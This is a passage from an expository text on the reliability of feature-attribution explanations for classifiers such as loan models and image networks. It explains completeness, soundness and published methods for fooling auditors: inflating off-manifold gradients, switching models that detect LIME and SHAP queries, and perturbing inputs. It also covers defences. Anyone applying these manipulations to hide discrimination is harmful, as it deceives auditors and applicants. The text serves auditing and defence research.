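Linear models don't have this problem. If the auditor knows that a model is linear, an attribution of 0.2 for an income of 2 (with a baseline of 0) means that income has a weight of 0.1 everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much SHAP reveals about the many kinds of model between linear models and neural networks. For d features, the SHAP values and the output give d equations, but there are 2ᵈ − 1 unknowns, which are averages of the model, one for each set of features. With 10 features, that makes 10 equations for 1,023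 unknowns. A very rich class may contain models that fit any sample of decisions and still satisfy the equations, in which case the explanation rules out nothing about those decisions. In a more restricted class, the same equations can rule out a lot. An auditor can therefore learn more from the same SHAP values if the bank also has to prove what type of model it uses.

The theorem doesn't cover gradients because they aren't complete. The gradient at 2 is 1 for model A and -1 for model B, which correctly describes how each model responds to tiny changes. But it describes only tiny changes, and for the clip model in the previous section it was badly misleading about the change from woman to man.

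The theorem also covers only the marginal version of SHAP, the one that treats the features as independent.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies that SHAP can answer all of these questions if one looks at more than one explanation. SHAP values for many inputs trace a curve for each feature, and the auditor can read the direction from the curve. In the one-feature example, model B's attribution falls from 2.1 at x = 1.9 to 1.9 at x = 2.1, so increasing x lowers the output there. *InstaSHAP* presents this as compatible with the theorem, which concerns explanations of single inputs. The reply is right, but it doesn't help with most of what an individual applicant would care about, since she receives only one explanation. It is more useful to an auditor, and it is much the same remedy as Bilodeau and colleagues propose, because producing those explanations means running the model at many inputs.

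For a yes-or-no feature like gender, the curve has only two points. If gender enters the score as a separate term, the man's attribution for gender minus the woman's equals the difference that gender makes to their scores. The baseline cancels, and it doesn't matter how the model behaves between the two values. An auditor can then measure gender's effect by comparing explanations for both sexes. This method doesn't work when gender interacts with other features, and *InstaSHAP* describes interactions as SHAP's real limitation.

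Sum completeness still has some value. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* defends it by arguing that a reader can understand one complete explanation without comparing it with others. The paper adds that what matters after that is how the method divides the total. Completeness works like the rule that a company's books must balance, which can prove that something is missing but can't reveal an expense under the wrong heading.

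### Credit under the wrong heading

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects models for which SHAP gives 0 to a feature that matters to the prediction. Some are continuous and have a limit on how steeply the output can change, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps. A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show how it happens.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
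|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 1.5. An applicant with "yes" for both features has an output of 1. If SHAP fills in feature 1 first, the expected output drops from 1.5 to 1, a change of -0.5. If it fills in feature 2 first, the expected output drops to 0.5, and feature 1 then raises it to 1, a change of +0.5. These two changes average to 0, so feature 1 gets no credit. Feature 2 gets -1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to -0.5.

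The attributions add up to -0.5, the difference between her output and the average. But changing feature 2 would leave her output at 1, while changing feature 1 would reduce it to 0. Anyone using this explanation to find which feature her result depends on would pick the wrong one. If feature 1 were gender, a complete and correctly computed explanation would not show that her result depends on it.

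The opposite can happen too, when a feature gets credit although it has no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose a bank wants to estimate salaries, but its records show only total deposits, which include refunds of travel expenses. The refunds are unrelated to salary. The best model subtracts them:

score = deposits − refunds

An applicant with deposits of 3 and refunds of 1 has a score of 2. Someone with the same salary and no refunds has deposits of 2 and gets the same score, so the bank doesn't hold the applicant's refunds against her. But Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives +3 to deposits and -1 to refunds, so she might conclude that it does.

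Statisticians call a feature like the refunds a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites work by Wilming and colleagues showing that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give such variables importance. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. The attribution correctly shows an auditor that the model uses the refunds, but it misleads a developer looking for the causes of good repayment, because refunds are unrelated to salary.

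Rankings can also mislead when two features carry the same information. In the bank's data, tax is always 0.4 times income, so the models 0.1 × income and 0.25 × tax give every real applicant the same score. For an applicant with an income of 2, the first model's attributions are 0.2 for income and 0 for tax, while the second model's are 0 for income and 0.2 for tax. Chance in training may determine which model the bank gets.

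Nobody can then produce a ranking that matches whichever model the bank has, stays the same when the bank retrains, and always puts one feature above the other. Always putting income first is wrong for the second model, and always putting tax first is wrong for the first. (Some work calls a ranking "complete" when it decides every pair, which is unrelated to whether attributions add up.) Averaging the attributions over many trained models gives a stable ranking, but here it ties the two features at 0.1 each, which describes neither model. An auditor has to establish what one particular model does to its applicants, so a faithful ranking is more useful to the auditor than a stable one, even if it changes with the next retraining. The same ambiguity arises when a permitted feature closely tracks gender, and a low rank for gender is then weak evidence of how the model treats women.

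### Soundness

A bank lends to applicants who score above zero. One applicant's score is the sum of many contributions, +5 in total from some features and -4 from the others, so the bank accepts her. Showing only the positive contributions seems to explain the acceptance, but showing only the negative ones would explain a refusal equally well. We learn little about why the bank accepted her from a method that could justify either decision.

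In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) make this argument with terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. They treat a heatmap, which marks the important pixels in an image, as a proof that the network assigns the image a certain label. A good method should be able to justify the labels to which the network gives a high probability and fail to justify the others. They note that this completeness differs from the sum property.

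A proof is checked by keeping only the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, turning the rest grey, and running the network on the result. The label's probability is then averaged over all possible numbers of kept pixels. The completeness score is this average divided by the label's probability on the full image, and the soundness score is the inverse of that ratio. Both scores are capped at 1. An image's final scores are the lowest across all labels.

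A false label is surprisingly easy to justify. Gupta and colleagues took a photograph of a bird to which the network gave a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 of being a frog, and searched for the pixels that would best support "frog". With those pixels kept and the rest grey, the average probability of "frog" was about 0.71. Every visible pixel came from the bird photograph, but the positions of the grey pixels can also affect the network's output.

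Choosing a method by completeness alone can lead to the wrong choice, as another image shows. The network gave the image a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". One version of the paper's own method produced heatmaps that scored 0.70 and 0.29 on the two labels. Its completeness was a perfect 1, but its soundness was only 0.44, because its score for "desktop computer" was more than twice the network's probability. A version with a heavier penalty on ragged heatmaps had a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 0.89.

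They then scored a range of methods on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The methods included gradient times input and one by Phang and colleagues that trains a separate network to produce the heatmaps.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues, coarse heatmaps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
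| Gupta and colleagues, full-resolution heatmaps | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Random heatmap | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Full resolution gives a method more freedom to find a pattern that triggers the label, which helps it slightly in justifying true labels and much more in justifying false ones. Soundness alone can mislead, because the random heatmap scores better on it than the full-resolution method simply by seldom justifying any label.

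Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the method by Phang and colleagues computes a heatmap for the most likely label and returns the same one for every other label. This makes the method more sound, because it never tries to justify a false label. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness rose sharply with no loss of completeness. They call this cheating, though they say it may be unintentional. To expose it, they tested how well each method justified labels that the network hadn't chosen but still gave a probability of at least 0.01. The methods that reused one heatmap did badly.

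Gupta and colleagues' scores evaluate an explanation method, not the individual explanations that a provider later gives out using that method. The researchers warn that the scores are only a sanity check and that someone might present good scores as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses.

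## Changing the explanation while the outputs stay the same

A bank can change its model's explanations without changing any of the model's decisions, because the explanations depend partly on how the model behaves off the data manifold. Anders and colleagues show this with the discriminatory loan model, after adding the applicant's tax payment as a third feature.

### Hiding gender behind income and tax

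The original model has weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for tax. Every real applicant pays 40% of income in tax, so the expression 0.4 × income − tax is zero for all of them. The bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing anyone's result. Anders and colleagues add it 1,000 times:

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

which is the same as

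score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × tax

Take a man with an income of 1, who therefore pays 0.4 in tax. Gradient times input gives these contributions to his score:

| | Gender | Income | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | -400 | 1.0 |

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation also return the same numbers, because the model is linear. The original and altered explanations both add up to the man's score, so an auditor who checks the sum finds no completeness gap. But if we ignore the signs, gender makes up 90% of the original explanation and about 0.1% of the altered one. Anders and colleagues scale their explanations to a fixed total before plotting them, and on such a chart the altered model seems to base its score only on money.

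The bank has left gender's contribution unchanged and only put much larger numbers next to it. An auditor with the unscaled numbers could add the contributions of income and tax, which carry the same information. The sum is 400.1 - 400 = 0.1, which gives back the original explanation. This would be much harder with hundreds of features and no list of which ones depend on each other.

An auditor can expose the altered model by running it on one off-data input. If the auditor enters the same man with a tax payment of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the original model still gives him 1.0, but the altered model gives him 0.9 + 400.1 - 500 = -99. No sensible credit model would lower his score by 100 for such a small difference in tax.

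That query proves that something is wrong with the model, but doesn't show what the bank is hiding. To find that out, the auditor can query the model with a woman who has an income of 1 and a tax payment of 0.4. Both models give her -0.8, compared with the man's 1.0. The bank can't conceal this difference by changing the model off the manifold, because both people are on it. The woman is also a better baseline for Integrated Gradients, which then gives the man 1.8 for gender and 0 for every other feature under either model.

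The trick also requires tax to be exactly 0.4 times income. If a clerk enters 0.401 instead of 0.400, the man's altered score drops from 1.0 to 0. If the government raises the rate to 41%, it drops to -9. Real records contain rounding errors and exceptions, so a bank that wanted to keep its decisions unchanged would have to settle for a smaller multiple. With 10 instead of 1,000, the contributions are 0.9, 4.1 and -4, and gender is back up to 10% of the total. Anders and colleagues didn't face this problem because they generated their data artificially. (They had first tried the method on two real credit datasets, but the licences didn't allow them to publish the results.)

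### The general theorem

Suppose realistic inputs form a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D features. From any real record, d independent directions stay on the manifold and D − d leave it. The model's outputs on real records determine its gradient along the manifold, since they show how the output changes from one real record to the next, but they don't restrict the gradient in the other directions.

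Anders and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take any model g whose gradient is bounded, and any target explanation t. Then there is another model that gives exactly the same output as g at every point on the manifold, and whose explanation h satisfies

(1/D) × [(h₁ − t₁)² + … + (h_D − t_D)²] ≤ d/D

at every such point. The left side is the mean squared error between the explanation the bank gets and the one it wants. The bound assumes that someone has scaled both explanations to lie between -0.5 and 0.5, which makes no difference to how the features compare with each other.

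The bound comes from counting the directions that can contribute error. If we choose axes that line up with the manifold, the bank can match the target exactly along the D − d directions that point off the manifold, so these contribute no error. The other d directions contribute at most 1 each, because of the scaling. The total error is at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound.

Proving that a smooth model with the desired gradients exists is harder when the manifold is curved. The proof starts with the original model and adds a term that is zero on the manifold and grows at the desired rate with distance from it. It does this separately around each real record, then blends the pieces together. In the loan example, the real applicants lie on a flat surface, so one term is enough. That term is 0.4 × income − tax, and 1,000 sets its rate of growth.

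The bound is strong for images. Each picture in FashionMNIST, a standard test set of clothing images, has 784 pixels, and Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to estimate the manifold around each picture. So d/D is about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2 per pixel on a scale of length 1. The bound is very weak for the loan model, where d/D is 2/3 if we treat gender and income as the two directions along the manifold. The bank can't get an arbitrary explanation, and gender keeps its weight of 0.9. The manipulation works only because the bank can make the model as steep as it likes in the remaining direction.

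The clip model from earlier used the same freedom for gender, since no real applicant has a gender value between -1 and +1. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this kind of choice using a Rashomon set, a set of models that make nearly the same predictions. Some models in the set use a protected feature in the same way on all real records, yet an explanation method ranks that feature first for one model and low for another.

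The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold and that d is much smaller than D. It establishes only that a suitable function exists, not that a network of a given design can represent it or that training could find it. The proof covers the gradient, gradient times input, and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. It doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, which also depends on gradients away from the input.

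### Experiments on image classifiers

To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Anders and colleagues made altered copies of classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They trained each copy to reproduce the original's outputs but give explanations that resembled a picture of the number 42. This worked on test pictures as well as training pictures. The explanations had a structural similarity to the 42 of about 0.8, where identical pictures score 1. The mean squared error in the output probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

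The outputs were harder to preserve on the colour photographs, where accuracy fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the explanation method, and the output error was between 0.006 and 0.009. That is still a small loss for the provider, and an auditor who has never seen the original classifier cannot compare the manipulated one with it.

In the example pictures, one altered model produced the 42 under the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So the manipulation works on Integrated Gradients in practice, even though the proof doesn't cover it. The attributions from Integrated Gradients must still add up to the change in output, but with hundreds of pixels, many different sets of attributions have the same sum, including some that form a 42.

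In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already altered larger networks, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one version, the explanation highlighted the frame of the picture, wherever the object was. In others, it gave less weight to the pixels that had mattered most, or moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible from its original position. The three original networks named the right class for 72.4% to 76.1% of the photographs, and the altered versions were 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate. When a network could name five classes and only one had to be right, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

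Heo and colleagues then checked whether altering a network to fool one explanation method also fooled others. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 photographs for which the explanation moved to the frame, judged by a threshold they chose. They computed the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) at a late layer, which gives coarser pictures than computing them for each pixel.

| Network | Method targeted | GradCAM fooled | LRP fooled | Gradient fooled |
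|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| VGG19 | GradCAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | GradCAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |
| DenseNet121 | GradCAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |

Manipulations aimed at LRP usually changed the gradient explanation too, but those aimed at GradCAM hardly affected LRP. An auditor who applies several methods therefore has some chance of noticing a manipulation aimed at one of them. But different methods' explanations also differ a lot without any manipulation, so a difference justifies investigation but doesn't prove fraud.

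Making an explanation highlight a particular wrong object was less reliable. Heo and colleagues used pictures that each contained an elephant and a fire engine, and tried to swap the explanations for the two. When they targeted LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of the pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether one altered network had really started using the frame, which would make its new explanations correct. They disturbed pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the prediction suffered. Using the order from the original network's explanations damaged both networks' predictions about equally. Using the order from the altered explanations did less damage than disturbing pixels at random. The altered network was therefore still using the old pixels, and its explanations were wrong. An auditor can run the same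 kind of test without the original network, by comparing the damage from disturbing the pixels that the explanation ranks highest with the damage from disturbing randomly chosen ones.

Another check, adding small random numbers to the weights, didn't reveal the manipulation because it affected the original and altered networks in much the same way. GradCAM had passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which shows that a method can respond properly to the weights and still be easy to fool.

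Heo and colleagues also altered a network that predicted people's incomes so that race and sex no longer appeared important, while its accuracy stayed essentially the same. They argue that a regulator can't detect the bias in such a model without the original model or the training data. This seems too pessimistic, because a regulator who can run the model can change the sex in a record and see whether the prediction changes, whatever the explanation shows.

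### Six methods at once

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues tried to use a single alteration to a model to hide a protected feature from six explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LIME and an approximation of SHAP. The models used tables of personal data, including census records and credit applications.

Before the alteration, Integrated Gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people in the census data. Afterward, it did so for about five people. The number fell from about 4,000 to 29 for LIME, and from about 3,800 to almost none for SHAP, even though the alteration targeted only gradients.

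The outputs also changed, however. Across the datasets and protected features, average test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the altered models gave a different answer in 7% to 19% of the test cases. A bank that altered its model this way would refuse some customers it used to accept, and an auditor with a file of past decisions could find them.

These changes also make it less certain that the altered models were hiding anything. A model that has partly stopped using gender ought to get a lower attribution for it. Dimanov and colleagues think the altered models mostly went on using the protected feature, because those models were more accurate than models trained with that feature held constant. But their plots of the average output against the value of the protected feature show that the relationship had changed considerably in some cases. On three measures of fairness, some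 altered models were worse than the originals and others were better. The experiment shows that a low attribution is poor evidence of fairness, but it is weaker evidence that a provider could hide a given form of discrimination while keeping it intact.

### Projecting the explanation onto the manifold

The bank can choose the part of the gradient that points away from the manifold, so Anders and colleagues propose removing that part before showing anyone the explanation. This leaves the projection of the gradient onto the manifold. If two models agree on the whole manifold, they have the same projected gradient at every real record.

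In the loan example, the direction that leaves the manifold is n = (0, 0.4, -1), in the order gender, income, tax. For a model with weights w, the projected gradient is

w − (w·n / n·n) × n

where the dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding up the products. Here n·n is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16. For the original model, w·n is 0.04, so we subtract about 0.034 times n. For the altered model, w·n is 1,160.04, so we subtract about 1,000.034 times n. The results are

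original: (0.9, 0.1, 0) → (0.9, 0.086, 0.034)

altered: (0.9, 400.1, -1000) → (0.9, 0.086, 0.034)

Gender is again by far the largest entry in both. The original model doesn't use tax, but the 0.034 for tax is correct when combined with the entry for income. Tax rises by 0.4 whenever income rises by 1, so the two entries together imply an increase of 0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034 = 0.1, which is correct for every real applicant. The projection doesn't show whether the model uses income or tax.

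Multiplying the projected gradient by the man's values gives 0.9, 0.086 and 0.014, which still add up to 1.0 because his record and the all-zeros baseline lie on the same flat surface. On a curved manifold, the results are not guaranteed to add up this way, so an auditor who uses the projection may no longer be able to check the sum.

Nobody has a formula like tax = 0.4 × income for images, so the manifold has to be estimated from examples. For the digits and the clothing, Anders and colleagues found the training pictures most similar to a given picture and fitted a flat surface through them. For the colour photographs, even the most similar pictures were too different from one another, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. They used these to work out which small changes keep a picture realistic. This took about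 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that doing the same for a dataset like ImageNet would be challenging and require a lot of computation.

After the projection, the explanations of the original and altered classifiers looked much alike and were less noisy. Ordinary training also leaves the off-manifold gradients more or less arbitrary, so removing them reduces noise even in the original classifier's explanations.

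A provider who knows about the projection can try to manipulate the projected explanations directly. When Anders and colleagues tried this, the explanations resembled the 42 much less than before but still changed somewhat. Some change is expected because the estimated manifold is only approximate and the altered model's outputs don't exactly match the original's. Estimating the manifold also requires representative data, which an auditor may have to get from the bank.

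The calculation above treats gender, a yes-or-no feature, as if it could take any value, which puts all applicants on one flat surface. The real applicants lie on two separate lines, one for men and one for women, and changing gender slightly moves an applicant to a point on neither line. Projecting onto those lines would remove gender from all explanations, including ones that haven't been manipulated. Projecting onto the flat surface doesn't help with the clip model, because its gradient for gender is already 0. For a feature like gender, it is better to switch the value and run the model again.

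Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend that LIME and SHAP query the model only on the data manifold, because a model can also exploit the off-manifold inputs these methods create.

### Changing the input

Someone who can't change the model may still be able to change the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The network still classified the image as a dog with almost the same confidence, but the explanation looked like one for a photograph of a cat. The researchers could also make the explanation spell out a sentence stating that it was manipulated.

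They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen images for each of six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The predicted class never changed, and the output probabilities typically changed by around 0.001. Gradient explanations for three other networks gave comparable results. Each altered photograph affects only its own explanation, whereas an altered model gives wrong explanations for everyone. Because the model itself is unchanged, an auditor who inspects only the model will not find the manipulation.

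A function with two features is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the output is the larger feature, max(x₁, x₂), and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.01) |

The two inputs differ by 0.01 in each feature and have the same output, but all the credit goes to the first feature at one input and to the second feature at the other. Both sets of Integrated Gradients are complete. Neither explanation is wrong, because the output at each point depends only on the larger feature. But a reader would expect two almost identical inputs with the same output to have similar explanations.

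Dombrowski and colleagues trace this to curvature. A contour line of a function joins inputs that have the same output, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For max(x₁, x₂), the contour line for an output of 1.01 runs straight up to (1.01, 1.01), then turns a sharp corner and continues to the left. Moving the input along the line and around that corner doesn't change the output, but it turns the gradient by 90 degrees. ReLU networks have contours made of flat pieces joined at corners, in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a corner is often close by.

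They prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. Let h be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same output. If the function is smooth and its gradient doesn't come too close to zero, then

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ λ × distance from p to q along the contour

where λ is the greatest curvature of the contour in that area. At a sharp corner, the curvature is infinite, so the limit is useless for an ordinary ReLU network. It becomes useful when one replaces each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of the same function. A number β sets how sharp the bend is, and a very large β gives back the ReLU. For such networks, λ is at most β × C, where C depends on the network's weights. Lowering β therefore lowers the limit on how much anyone can change the explanation with a small step.

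### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy, then, is to compute the explanation from a copy of the model in which softplus replaces the ReLUs, while the original model still makes the decisions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well. In the example, we can write max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then replace the ReLU with softplus. With β = 1, the gradient is about 0.5 for each feature at both inputs, so moving from one input to the other hardly changes it.

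SmoothGrad, an older technique, has a similar effect. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and softplus are equivalent for a network with a single layer, if the noise has the right distribution and SmoothGrad averages over enough copies. For deeper networks, they only observed that the results look similar. Softplus needs one calculation, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

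Smoothing recovered the original explanations of manipulated photographs for all six methods. When Dombrowski and colleagues aimed their manipulation at the smoothed explanations instead, it had some effect, but much less. The drawback of smoothing is that the explanation now describes a smoothed copy of the network. At (1.01, 1), a tiny change in the second feature has no effect on the real output, yet the smoothed explanation gives that feature half the credit. This is reasonable for studying changes of 0.5 but misleading for changes of 0.001.

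Smoothing can also make it harder to manipulate an explanation by altering the model. Heo and colleagues tried to move SmoothGrad's explanations to the frame of the picture and lost around 10% of top-five accuracy in getting a convincing result. The clip model shows why averaging can help. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a man's gender value of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies land between -0.5 and 0.5, where the gradient for gender is 2. The average gradient is then about 0.3, while the plain gradient is 0. For a model that doesn't use gender, both would be 0.

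But smoothing doesn't expose the altered loan model with tax. That model is linear, so its gradient is (0.9, 400.1, -1000) at every input, and averaging identical gradients changes nothing. Projection exposes that model but not the clip model, which smoothing does expose. An auditor who doesn't know how a provider has altered a model would have to try both methods.

### Work since 2025

Dombrowski and colleagues needed full access to the network to compute their alterations. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) showed in *EXIAA* that access to the model's predictions and explanations can be enough. They tested small changes to ImageNet photographs on two networks and compared them with random noise. The table shows results for one of their fainter settings, with explanations from a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs. The change in the explanation is the sum of the absolute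 differences from the original, as a percentage of the original.

| Network | Change in explanation | Same, with random noise | Change in confidence | Same, with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 points | 0.43 points |
| ViT-B16 | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 points | 0.18 points |

On ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which is a more recent type of network, the deliberate changes had more than twice the effect of noise. On ResNet-18, they had barely more effect than noise, and at some settings slightly less. An accidental disturbance such as noise can change an explanation by about a third, so an auditor who finds a large difference between the explanations of two nearly identical pictures has only weak evidence that somebody tampered with one of them.

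Other researchers have tried to guarantee that an explanation won't change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on randomized smoothing, a technique for protecting a classifier's predictions. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the class that the classifier predicts most often. Earlier work proved that this answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance of the original. The 2025 paper treats an explanation as a set of labels, one for each pixel, so the same reasoning applies to each pixel separately. Earlier guarantees for explanations covered only the image as a whole, which made them hard to interpret.

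*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing certificates for attributions rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and often guarantee very little. It proposes a softer, probabilistic guarantee that works with any attribution method, and finds that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. Researchers use "stability" for several different properties, so an auditor who is offered a certificate should ask which changes it covers.

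Certificates of this kind also apply only to a fixed model. The bank's altered loan model has the same gradient for every applicant, so changing the input cannot change the explanation. The explanation would therefore pass a stability test perfectly, even though it makes gender look irrelevant.

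## Models that behave differently on the explainer's queries

Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP feed to a model could not belong to real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imitated LIME's queries by adding random noise to every entry of a record, which can turn a yes-or-no entry like gender into 0.4 or -1.3. SHAP substitutes values that are each realistic on their own, but it may combine an applicant's income with somebody else's tax payment.

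Slack and colleagues plotted real records together with LIME-style copies and found the two groups in visibly different places. A provider can therefore train a second model to tell them apart. The bank could apply a discriminatory rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to everything else. Its customers would get discriminatory decisions, while LIME and SHAP would mostly describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues call this scaffolding, and we call the result a switching model. Like the theorem of Anders and colleagues, it relies on the provider being free to choose how the model behaves off the data manifold. But it works with any type of model, because it changes outputs rather than gradients.

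### Hiding race and gender

Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets. COMPAS contains the criminal histories and personal details of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and labels each one as being at high or low risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities and records whether each has a rate of violent crime above the median. German Credit lists 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad customers.

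For each dataset, they wrote a model that discriminated as much as possible, using only race for the first two and only gender for the loans. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race for the first two datasets, and the size of the repayments relative to income for the loans. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first, and how often the switching model made the same decision as the discriminatory one on new records.

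| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME fooled, one harmless feature | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP fooled, one harmless feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP fooled, two harmless features | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Same decisions, model aimed at LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decisions, model aimed at SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. For one defendant, its coefficient for race went from -0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the attack used two harmless features. Slack and colleagues attribute this to sum completeness, which makes SHAP divide the total among several features, including race, when no single feature accounts for it.

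The models aimed at SHAP also changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions. These changes weaken the result, since a bank that applies the harmless rule to a quarter of its customers discriminates less. However, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reports the same kind of test, in which the models kept at least 97% of the decisions on Communities and Crime but only 83% on German Credit.

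The decisions change because the second model misclassifies some real people's records as queries. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, it classified 99% of records correctly when the queries came from LIME, but only 71% to 85% when they came from SHAP. Slack and colleagues varied the second model's accuracy on COMPAS. LIME continued to show race until the second model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) reached about 0.8, and then abruptly stopped. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but race disappeared from them completely only when the second model was very accurate.

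Slack and colleagues found that changing an explainer's settings did not stop the manipulation. It worked as well as before when they varied how strongly LIME favours nearby copies or how many typical records SHAP uses for its substitutions, and it worked even better when they replaced SHAP's typical records with a single record of zeros. Switching between LIME and SHAP was more useful to an auditor, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME.

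Counterfactual explanations have a related weakness, because the search for one depends on where it starts. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on the Communities and Crime dataset. The method of Wachter and colleagues found an average distance to a favourable decision of 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the non-protected group. But when the researchers first added a particular small change to the non-protected group's records, that group's average distance fell to 1.8. An auditor who used only the original records would think both groups could reverse a refusal equally easily.

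### A Shapley example

The effect on SHAP is easy to calculate for a bank whose records have three entries, each 0 or 1: gender g (1 for men), income i and tax t. In real records, tax always equals income. One model returns g, so the bank lends to every man and no woman. The switching model returns g if t = i, and i otherwise. The two models make the same decision for every real applicant.

The applicant's record is (1, 1, 1) and the background record is (0, 0, 0). SHAP takes each entry from one record or the other, which gives eight possible records.

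| Entries from the applicant | Record (g, i, t) | Could be real | Gender model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| g | (1, 0, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| i | (0, 1, 0) | no | 0 | 1 |
| t | (0, 0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 |
| g, i | (1, 1, 0) | no | 1 | 1 |
| g, t | (1, 0, 1) | no | 1 | 0 |
| i, t | (0, 1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| g, i, t | (1, 1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |

For the gender model, filling in g always raises the output by 1, and filling in the other entries does nothing. The attributions are (1, 0, 0). For the switching model, the effect depends on the order:

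| Order | Change from g | Change from i | Change from t |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, i, t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g, t, i | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| i, g, t | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| i, t, g | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| t, g, i | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t, i, g | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | -1/3 |

Gender now has the same attribution as income, although the decisions haven't changed. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, so checking the sum can't distinguish them.

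Gender still gets 2/3 because half of the eight records could be real. The manipulation becomes stronger when more entries depend on each other. Suppose k entries, including income, always agree in real records, and the switching model returns i whenever they don't. Filling in gender changes the output only if it comes before all k entries or after all of them. Gender is equally likely to be in any of the k + 1 positions relative to those entries, so its attribution is 2/(k + 1). With nine such entries, gender gets 0.2 and income gets about 0.98.

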